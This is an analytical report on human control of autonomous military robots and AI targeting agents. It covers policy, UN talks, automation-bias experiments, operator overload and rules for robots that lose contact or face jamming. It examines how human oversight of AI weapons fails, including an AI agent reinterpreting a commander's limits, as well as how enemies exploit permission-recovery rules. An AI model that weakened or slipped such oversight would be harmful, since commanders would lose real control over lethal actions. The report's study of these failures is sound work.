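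None of this is law yet. The House passed its defence bill 216 to 212 in July, but a vote to begin debate on the Senate version failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reported that the House version separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. In mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise.

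If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The provisions would have a good chance of coming back, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely follows, is in line to chair the committee.

### The British rules

British policy is similarly flexible. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits set beforehand. A commander who sets limits on where and when a robot operates, and which types of target it may attack, might therefore be sufficiently involved without approving each shot.

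The ministry opposed weapons that would operate without such involvement and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. How much that rules out depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

Detailed requirements are in JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rules on "dependable AI". They apply to AI across defence, from office software to weapons, and put five ethical principles into practice:

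- People's interests come first in decisions about an AI system, including the interests of those whom it may harm.
- Named people are responsible for the system, and it is clear how they control it throughout its life.
- The people who use it understand it well enough for their role.
- Developers and users look for bias and unintended harm and reduce them.
- The system is reliable, robust and secure.

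Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, who oversees how its projects meet the principles. Teams have to assess and record the risks, and riskier uses get more scrutiny. For a ground robot in ASGARD, the assessment should cover the robot, the software that ranks its reports and the person who decides. JSP 936 is an internal policy that the ministry can change without a vote in Parliament.

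British policy may be loosening. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions, in one line, a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This is weak evidence, and "choose" could mean anything from proposing a target to attacking it. According to the army, a person still makes the decision in ASGARD.

### The UN weapons talks

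The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's review conference that November. American and Russian negotiators had first secured the removal of several safeguards from the draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relayed a Washington Post report. The most important safeguard for a kill chain required a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike. They also removed requirements that systems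 work "predictably" and "reliably".

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries had supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

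The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, because after more than a decade of discussion the experts have a mandate to write rules, but any state can still keep them weak or voluntary.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. It wouldn't need American or Russian consent, but it wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

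### Should a person have to approve each attack?

#### A ban on weapons without human control

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Neither proposal would ban every weapon that can select a target, so a robot that shoots down drones might remain legal under restrictions.

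The argument for a ban is strongest for robots that search for human targets. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked can depend on a gesture or on what they were doing a minute ago, and mistakes are irreversible. Guterres also calls such weapons "morally repugnant". The UN human rights office worries that armed groups and criminals will get them too.

Enforcement would be difficult. A single setting may determine whether a robot needs a person's permission to attack. An inspector couldn't see that setting from outside, and a soldier could change it after the inspection. A rule against targeting people also needs to address crewed vehicles, since a robot that attacks a truck will probably kill the driver.

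#### Human judgement without a fixed approval step

Under American and British policy, people can exercise judgement at different points. For a counter-drone gun, it may be enough for a person to choose where it operates and be ready to switch it off, but before a strike on a building, someone should examine that building. A universal approval step would treat these cases alike, and it could become a formality if the person had two seconds to decide.

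This position is weak because it sets no minimum. Governments can call almost any arrangement appropriate, and the public usually can't see what they approved. The position would be stronger if governments published minimum conditions for each type of target, such as a maximum area and duration for any attack permission, but neither country has done so.

#### Wider delegation for speed

Suppose 30 drones attack a convoy and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. Approving one shot per drone takes two and a half minutes, during which drones flying at 30 metres per second cover 4.5 kilometres. Letting software decide when to fire makes sense here, especially if the gun can fire only at small flying objects. It also helps where jamming would block approvals.

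Speed is a much weaker reason to delegate attacks on fixed sites, such as the building at Minab, or on people who pose no immediate threat. Faster enemy robots may justify faster defences, but they don't make it easier to tell a soldier from a civilian.

Part of the disagreement is about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better test results could in principle answer. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that some command decisions are too consequential to give to machines whatever the merits of AI, so even a detector that never made a mistake would not answer its objection.

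## Does human approval amount to control when machines prepare the choice?

Human approval amounts to control only if the approver has the means and the time to find out that the software is wrong. The person who approves an attack usually sees what software has selected, merged and labelled, and may have no other view of the target. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe a basic premise of meaningful human control, which is that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, isn't enough.

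### The argument about AI agents

Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, goes further in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), arguing that some AI agents leave the approver so little to judge that approval can't count as control, however careful the approver is. The argument concerns agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps, uses tools such as sensors and databases, and repeats the process until the results meet the goal. For example, a commander might tell it that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. With older software, programmers had to anticipate each goal before the mission.

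Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful, and argues that each takes a decision away from people.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Task another sensor, or proceed at lower confidence, without asking | When the evidence is good enough |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a drone video with a patrol report that contradicts it | What conflicting reports mean |
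| Goal-directed behaviour | Split an order into smaller goals and reorder them as events change | What the commander's intent requires in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Raise a threat estimate because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush | Which past events matter |

At a minimum, Davidovic requires human judgement to help explain why forces struck one target and not another. How data are selected and interpreted usually provides much of that explanation, so if an agent does both, the final approval explains little. Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out the suspect's alibi.

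The conclusion covers agents that merge data or manage battles in lethal operations. Davidovic accepts that human control can still reduce the risks of simpler software that recognises objects. The detector at Fort Knox would probably belong to the simpler group, but a headquarters agent that merged the robots' reports would not.

#### Will armies let agents merge and interpret the data?

AI agents will probably prepare choices for human approval, although there is little public evidence that they do so now. Davidovic cites the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* reports that in August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated software that interprets soldiers' intent and lets them direct air and ground robots in ordinary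 language. But Davidovic found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice has an LLM-based agent at its core.

Software already does much of the selection, with or without agents. News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026) reports that AI processed 25,000 battlefield reports for commanders during the April exercise in Louisiana. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than 200 hours to read them. The brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, found LLMs much less useful for planning what to do next, because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

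#### Does this take judgement away from people?

Commanders have always worked from information that other people selected. Madison and colleagues note that modern operations are too complex for one person to understand quickly, so commanders depend on staff to process information and make recommendations. This dependence does not by itself rule out control, because if it did, few commanders would ever have had control.

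Unlike the agent's judgement, a staff officer's is human. This matters a lot if human control is meant to ensure that someone can be held responsible. If it is meant to ensure safety, it matters more whether the officer or the agent makes fewer serious mistakes, and Davidovic's argument doesn't settle that.

#### Does the data explain the strike better than the approval does?

Whether human approval amounts to control depends on what the operator does. Suppose 20 of 100 nominations are wrong. If the operator refuses 16 of those 20, the operator's judgement clearly helps explain what the unit attacked, but if the operator approves all 100, that judgement explains almost nothing. Access to the full police file would likewise change a prosecutor's position.

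Even a very good approver can't consider an object the software never nominated. The problem can also occur without an agent, as it did at Minab, where a database entry that people had failed to update explained the strike better than the final approval did.

#### Can people oversee an agent without another agent?

Davidovic argues that an agent makes too many choices for people to follow in real time, so any tool that helped them would also have to interpret data. This is too strong, because a simple program can enforce a boundary, or block any nomination that lacks a second sensor, without interpreting anything. Davidovic recommends fixed rules of this kind.

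People can also inspect a sample of the agent's choices afterwards. If the agent makes 10,000 choices a day and staff check 100 at random, they will soon notice a common error, but they have only a 1% chance of catching an error that occurs once that day. Neither fixed rules nor sampling would show whether the agent had interpreted the evidence for a particular target correctly.

Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and recommends better testing, stronger oversight tools and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. The argument is most convincing when an agent chooses all the evidence an approver sees, and much weaker when the approver can look at the target through a source the agent doesn't control.

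### One minute per object

Operators can also run out of time, even with simple software. If ten robots each nominate six objects an hour, one operator has 60 nominations to review, or one a minute. If radio calls and stuck robots take up 15 minutes of the hour, that leaves 45 seconds for each nomination.

Nominations also bunch. If they arrive at random, three or more will arrive in the same minute about 8% of the time. If each review takes 54 seconds and the operator has no other duties, the average nomination will wait about four minutes for review, during which an object moving at 5 metres per second could travel 1.2 kilometres. Cutting each review to 45 seconds would reduce the average wait to just over a minute, so the operator has a strong reason to hurry.

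Having one operator for ten robots is still a goal. Some Army robots have needed two soldiers each, according to an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*.

There are several ways to give the operator more time, all with costs:

| Change | Nominations per operator per hour | Time for each | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
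| None | 60 | 1 minute | Hurried reviews |
| Two more operators | 20 | 3 minutes | Two more soldiers on every shift |
| Merge repeated reports, if a third are repeats | 40 | 1.5 minutes | A wrong merge can hide a separate object |
| Raise the alert threshold | 22 | 2.7 minutes | The operator never sees some real targets |
| Use five robots | 30 | 2 minutes | The unit searches about half the area |

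If a careful check takes three minutes, three operators would be busy for the whole hour. A fourth would give them some spare time, but staffing four posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 12 people for ten robots. This would cancel much of the labour saving that makes robots attractive.

Putting two people on the same nomination may not help much either. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which crews over-relied on automation as often as individuals did. Participants did better when researchers warned them about this tendency and encouraged them to verify the system's output, and such a warning would cost far less than a second operator.

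The threshold example assumes that 12 of the 60 nominations each hour are real targets. A higher threshold removes 36 of the 48 false ones but also two of the real ones. Over a ten-hour mission, 20 real targets would never reach the operator, and nobody would know which ones. Filtering also lets software do more of the selecting, which worries Davidovic.

Computer security teams have faced this problem for years. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. In one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). At that rate, an operator's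 post receiving 60 alerts an hour around the clock would get about one real target a week. Studies of hospital alarms have found that people who get so many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which machines produce more than people can review. Approval becomes a reflex, and this can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails. Faster planning software adds to the load because people still have to judge the extra options it produces. In the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already be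 moving too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a false alert or to miss something because no alert appeared.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 135 people, and then another 423, played drone operators. Participants saw eight pictures marked with enemy or civilian symbols, each for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the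 time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second.

These results probably overstate the problem for trained operators, because the participants were students and people recruited online, and they couldn't look at the symbol again. But they gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, whereas an operator who sees a label along with the image may never form an independent opinion.

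Being able to check the evidence again doesn't always stop people from following a machine's bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real AI product might be wrong less often, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

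Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

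Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the trial counts suggest that this figure is inflated by people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. The study couldn't test whether people overlook objects that the software fails to flag, and answering a survey in a classroom is very different from making decisions in combat.

Expertise and a stake in the result seem to help people resist automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. The case of the radiologists suggests that expertise alone is not enough.

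More accurate software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose one detector is wrong in ten of 100 nominations and its operator catches eight of the mistakes, so two get through. Another is wrong in only one of 100, but its operator has grown complacent and catches a fifth of the mistakes, so 0.8 get through on average. The accurate detector is still the better choice, but nearly all of the safety comes from the software rather than the person approving.

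Fatigue is another problem, since robots can send target nominations all night. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues didn't improve performance when operators were alert. Tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's confidence is a poor safeguard.

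### The Army's simulation with 13 soldiers

The results of the Army Research Laboratory's two-week simulation, published on 30 September 2026, are more encouraging. The 13 soldiers running a mixed air and ground formation reported a stable workload. According to Military Times, the formation also adapted quickly and the soldiers developed effective ways to coordinate.

The simulation used only two robotic combat vehicles, far too few to test one operator with ten ground robots. Subjective workload measures how busy soldiers feel, and an operator who approves everything without looking might report a low workload. The published account gives no figures on how many wrong nominations the soldiers caught, so it can't show whether their approval was a real check. Another study by the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, listed cognitive load and soldiers' trust in robots among areas needing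 more research.

### Would removing the person be safer?

People also make fatal mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In 2015 US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute that attack to poor intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target properly.

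diena.lt's *Ar dirbtinis intelektas gali pakeisti generolus?* describes a US Air Force planning experiment in which software also outperformed people. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were acceptable. The software was 97% faster, and 90% of its options were acceptable. However, the Air Force deliberately put the people under stress, and some were working outside their specialities. The six software tools also weren't ready for full use. The experiment tested planning, which is a different skill from recognising a target.

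This is good evidence that a hurried person can make a decision worse, but it doesn't follow that software should attack alone. A safer rule for many targets would be to hold fire when the person and the software disagree. On Kahn and colleagues' account, that rule would have saved Flight 655. It would also let some real threats through, which may be too dangerous when a missile is seconds away.

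Some defences leave no time for such a rule, but automated air defences act only within narrow limits that people set in advance, as Dan Summers points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks). Before allied governments fully integrate AI into targeting, Summers wants them to agree which judgements should stay human.

Limits can be a real form of control. A commander who keeps a robot out of a village may prevent more harm than an operator with ten seconds to look at each image. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of human involvement and draws attention away from earlier decisions. DiNapoli would judge human control across several stages of a system's development and use.

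An agent might still misinterpret the commander's limits. Armies partly address this problem among people with confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and their plan so the commander can correct misunderstandings. Software could similarly display the boundaries, object types and smaller goals it has derived from an order for the commander to approve before any robot moves. Fixed code would then have to enforce the approved version, or the agent could reinterpret it later.

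Even well-enforced geographic limits are of little use for a robot searching for people, because a truck inside the boundary could be carrying soldiers or a family.

### How to tell whether approval is real

Human approval is substantive if the operator can see the underlying evidence, has enough time, is really free to refuse and knows the system's error rates. Armies can check each of these conditions.

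The operator needs to see the whole scene as well as the cropped image, along with the age and source of each report and any conflicting reports. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a long-term study of security analysts that recommends showing people evidence instead of recommendations. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request.

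In exercises, testers can plant false nominations whose errors are visible only in the underlying evidence. At two an hour, an operator would see 16 in an eight-hour shift. Even an operator who caught all 16 could have a true miss rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence, so testers need results from many shifts. They should keep planted nominations well away from live weapons.

Testers can measure how long careful operators need to reach the right answer, then compare that with decision times in the field. If a proper check takes 40 seconds and half of all approvals take less than five, operators aren't properly checking those cases. A long decision time is weaker evidence that an operator did check, because the operator may have been on the radio.

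An unanswered target nomination should expire and never turn into an attack. Wei and Shu add that people should be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the workflow. Refusing also shouldn't take more paperwork than approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers gain nothing from approving, which would rule out rewarding them for the number of strikes.

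Refusal rates can reveal that an operator is approving nominations without properly checking them. If 50 of 100 nominations are wrong and the operator approves 95, at least 45 of those approvals are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes tracking whether people disagree less often over time and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Fewer refusals could mean that the detector has improved, so testers should compare the trend with how often operators catch planted errors.

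The operator needs to know how often this version of the software is wrong about this kind of object in these conditions. People can respond sensibly to this information. Cadets in the West Point study changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Members of the public responded almost the same way in both cases.

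A unit could check whether an operator knows how reliable the system is by showing them 100 old nominations with known answers and asking how likely each is to be right. An operator who says 90% for a group of nominations that was right only half the time trusts the system far too much. The unit should repeat the test after every major model update, because the operator's experience with the old version may mislead them.

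## What may a robot do when it loses contact or its sensors degrade?

A robot that loses contact with its operator can't receive new orders, so it can do only what people have allowed in advance. Designers and commanders have to decide whether it should stop, return, carry on or even attack. They also have to decide what it may do once contact or good sensor data return, and an enemy with a jammer can influence when that happens.

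### Why ground robots lose contact

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers communication the hardest problem with ground robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*. A robot either stops or enters an uncontrolled state when terrain, buildings or trees cut off its control channel.

Distance can also break the link. Even on flat ground, the curve of the Earth comes between two antennas 1.5 metres high once they are about 10 kilometres apart. A company of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade typically gets a range of about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter, according to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*. One of its robots can switch automatically between 16 connection points to find the best link.

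Jamming GPS can cost a robot both its position and its Starlink connection, because a Starlink terminal needs GPS to locate itself before it can connect. The company's commander once helped another unit guide a robot that was carrying a wounded soldier and relied only on Starlink. The connection dropped every five metres, so the 1.7-kilometre trip took two and a half hours. A robot that turned back whenever it lost contact would not have completed the trip, which involved about 340 interruptions.

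An enemy can't jam a fibre-optic cable. In spring 2025 the Ukrainian defence technology agency Brave1 tested seven UGV models with such cables. The vehicles resisted jamming but stalled when the cables caught on debris and vegetation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's clever fiber optic robots outwit Russian jammers* (2025). A cable also limits the robot's range, and RAND notes that a blast or shrapnel can cut the cable.

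When a robot goes silent, the operator often can't tell whether it has been destroyed or a hill is blocking its signal. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough terrain keep robots from reaching their destination four times out of five.

### What the robot can do next

| Action | Main advantage | Main risk |
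|---|---|---|
| Stop | Easy to predict | The enemy can destroy or capture the robot |
| Return | May restore the link and save the robot | The robot may hit someone or lead the enemy to its crew |
| Keep observing | The robot can store what it sees and send it later | Reports may be old or have the wrong position |
| Continue an approved task | Supplies still arrive | Nobody can tell the robot that the situation has changed |
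| Attack within limits set in advance | Jamming alone doesn't stop the attack | Nobody can call the attack off |

A robot that loses contact can try to regain it in several ways. A US government patent, *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, describes a robot that stores its operator's latest commands and reverses them when the link breaks. This needs no map or satellite position, but a robot that slipped in mud on the way out won't follow quite the same path back. *When Good Comms Go Bad* describes other behaviours, such as driving uphill, heading for open space or moving towards the nearest teammate's last known position. High, open ground is good for radio but makes the robot easy to see.

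Robots can also repair the link themselves. *Communication Network Construction Behaviors for Robotic Convoying* (Noren, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a convoy in which individual robots drop out to act as relays, and the rest can re-establish a lost connection. This worked in simulation and on real hardware, though each robot used as a relay means one fewer reaches the destination.

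Some aircraft continue their mission when they lose contact. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page from the drone maker DeltaQuad, warns that one of the company's models does this by default, because operators expect to lose contact when they use its stealth setting. This is reasonable for a planned flight through open air, but a ground robot with the same default could drive into a new crater or a group of people. Because one setting can determine this behaviour, that setting belongs in the configuration baseline.

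The best choice depends on the task. A supply robot might continue along a road that soldiers have recently checked, but should probably stop if it is moving among friendly troops. An armed robot could keep driving and watching but no longer be allowed to fire.

### Losing permissions quickly and regaining them slowly

That kind of partial restriction is possible because the robot has a permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input. Under the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a person in command can authorise another person or software to control a system, and can later withdraw or transfer that authorisation. But a robot that is out of contact can't receive a withdrawal, so its permissions also need to expire automatically.

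In August 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed a rule for this in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Software should reduce a weapon's permissions as soon as the supporting evidence degrades, but restore them slowly. Otherwise one clean position reading or a brief return of the link could restore the right to attack. The process has four parts:

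1. **List the evidence each action needs.** Driving might need only working cameras, while nominating a target might also need a reliable position and a recent image.
2. **Use different rules for loss and recovery.** A failed mandatory check removes a permission immediately. Recovery takes evidence that persists, independent confirmation, new operator input, or some combination of these.
3. **Tie each restored permission to the evidence that earned it.** If that evidence changes before the robot acts, the permission lapses.
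4. **Attack the recovery rule in tests.** Testers jam or deceive the sensors, plot the permission state over time, and look for permissions that return too early.

Engineers already use unequal thresholds, known as hysteresis, in ordinary machines. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 won't keep switching when the room is at 20. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) applies the idea to systems such as autonomous vehicles. If a system's risk must fall well below the level that triggered recovery before it resumes normal operation, it can avoid swinging between the two modes.

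Switching rapidly between modes can be dangerous because it can make a system unstable even when each mode is stable by itself. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse showing this. Staying in each mode long enough, on average, prevents the instability. The result supports a delay between switches but doesn't determine how long an armed robot should wait.

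Delay in restoring a permission can leave a robot without it even when its sensor is healthy. Suppose software checks a sensor once a second, removes a permission after one failure and restores it after 30 passes in a row. If a healthy sensor fails 5% of checks at random, the robot will have the permission only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If the sensor fails only one check in 1,000, the robot will have it about 97% of the time. Immediate removal is therefore practical only for checks that rarely fail when the sensor is healthy.

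Waiting for a satellite position to hold steady is also weak protection against deception on its own, because an enemy who broadcasts a false position can hold it steady for 30 seconds as easily as for one. Checking the position against a different kind of sensor helps more, because the enemy then has to deceive both at once.

Oktenli reports no experiment and leaves the delays and required evidence to be set for each mission. That flexibility makes sense because a short-range defensive gun under mass attack may have to recover within seconds, while a loitering munition near civilians can wait. The Pentagon's test manual already requires testing under electronic attack, but Oktenli says the manual doesn't make the permission state a standard measurement.

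### A scout that loses its position

Suppose an unarmed UGV watches a road and nominates targets for artillery. It may nominate targets only while its own position is reliable. If it loses that reliability, its orders require 60 seconds of steady position readings and an independent check before it nominates again. The radio link works throughout.

| Time | Event | May it observe? | May it nominate? |
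|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The satellite position is reliable | Yes | Yes |
| 10:01:00 | The satellite position jumps 300 metres, but the wheels have covered only five | Yes | No |
| 10:01:40 | A plausible position arrives and the 60-second count starts | Yes | No |
| 10:01:55 | The position jumps again and the count goes back to zero | Yes | No |
| 10:04:00 | Plausible positions return and the count restarts | Yes | No |
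| 10:05:00 | The positions have been steady for 60 seconds, but nothing has confirmed them | Yes | No |
| 10:05:20 | Laser distances to three mapped landmarks agree with the satellite position | Yes | Yes, for new sightings |

If one plausible reading had been enough, the robot could have nominated targets for 15 seconds after 10:01:40, while someone was probably still interfering with its positioning. A 300-metre error could send shells into the next village.

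The robot's images are still useful while it can't nominate. It sends them marked as having no reliable position, and headquarters can send a drone to look. Staff should also recheck nominations from just before 10:01, because a false signal can shift the robot's reported position gradually before anyone notices a jump.

When a robot regains permission, its earlier sightings remain invalid. A truck it saw at 10:02, moving at 5 metres per second, could be a kilometre away by 10:05:20, so the robot has to find it again and measure its new position.

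The precaution costs four minutes and 20 seconds, in which a real target might escape. Another observer could still nominate it.

### The rule to end the attack or ask

Under the Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon should complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 edition limited only the time.

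A robot that has lost its link can't get human input, so it must end the attack if it can't stay within its limits. Losing the link doesn't trigger this rule by itself, so an autonomous weapon that can still determine its position and has time left may continue. The rule doesn't specify what evidence a weapon needs before it starts another engagement. Oktenli's recovery rule would fill that gap.

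The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or unguided munitions. The scout in the example and ordinary artillery shells could therefore fall outside it, even though a false position from the scout could kill people. The rule for suspending the scout's nominations would have to come from the unit's own orders and artillery procedures.

### When an approval should expire

An approval can go out of date even if the robot never loses contact. Oktenli wants it to lapse if the sensor frame, model version, navigation solution, target track or policy state changes before the weapon acts. Taken literally, this rule would cancel every approval within a tenth of a second if the camera takes ten frames a second. A workable rule has to define how much change cancels an approval.

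| What changes | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A truck goes behind a house and a similar one comes out | Ask again unless other evidence shows that it is the same truck |
| Surroundings | People gather beside the truck | Suspend the approval and reassess the civilian harm |
| Data | The position error grows from 18 to 60 metres | Suspend the approval until a new measurement is within the limit |
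| Software version | A new detector labels the object a tractor | Cancel the approval and review the evidence |
| Orders | The commander moves a boundary | Cancel approvals outside it |

Tan describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the link with the commander's original judgement, and wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly it defines a target group.

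The commander's approval should probably lapse. A tank moving at 5 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 113 square kilometres. A tank the swarm found there might well be a lawful target, but the commander would not have considered what was around it.

If an operator approves an attack because detector version 4.1 labelled an object an armoured vehicle, the approval should record that version. If the robot then restarts with another version, the approval is based on a label from software the robot no longer runs. A Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review of a previously approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms or intended targets take it outside what officials approved. That review covers the weapon as a whole, and the directive doesn't specify whether approvals of individual targets remain valid after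 a routine update.

With very strict expiry, an operator who already has to review one nomination a minute would have to approve the same vehicle repeatedly, and would probably stop looking closely.

### Could an enemy jam continuously to stay safe?

An enemy who knows that jamming reduces a robot's permissions has an obvious reason to jam all the time. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming, because the robot would then be allowed to act on poor evidence. Planners should instead decide before the mission what a robot can usefully do under jamming. It might still navigate, observe, keep tracking a target, relay data or return to a set place. Some types of target could remain eligible for attack if several independent onboard sensors agree.

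This reply is convincing for a scout, which mostly needs to watch, but weaker for an armed robot holding a trench alone, because enemy soldiers could walk past while it wasn't allowed to fire.

Slow recovery may also make it easier for an enemy to keep a robot from firing. With a 60-second wait, a short burst of interference every minute could stop a permission from ever returning. Oktenli acknowledges that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. With slow recovery, though, such interference causes missed attacks instead of attacks based on bad evidence. Missing an attack is usually the better mistake near civilians, but it could be fatal for soldiers who depend on the robot to shoot down drones.

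A second source of position data can shorten the wait without relaxing the standard of evidence. During Operation Vivaldi, according to Ryan, Ukraine's 3rd Corps used radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying through heavy GPS jamming.

### Last-stage autonomy in Ukraine

Last-stage autonomy is another response to jamming. A person selects the target, and software steers the weapon for the last part of its approach even if the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

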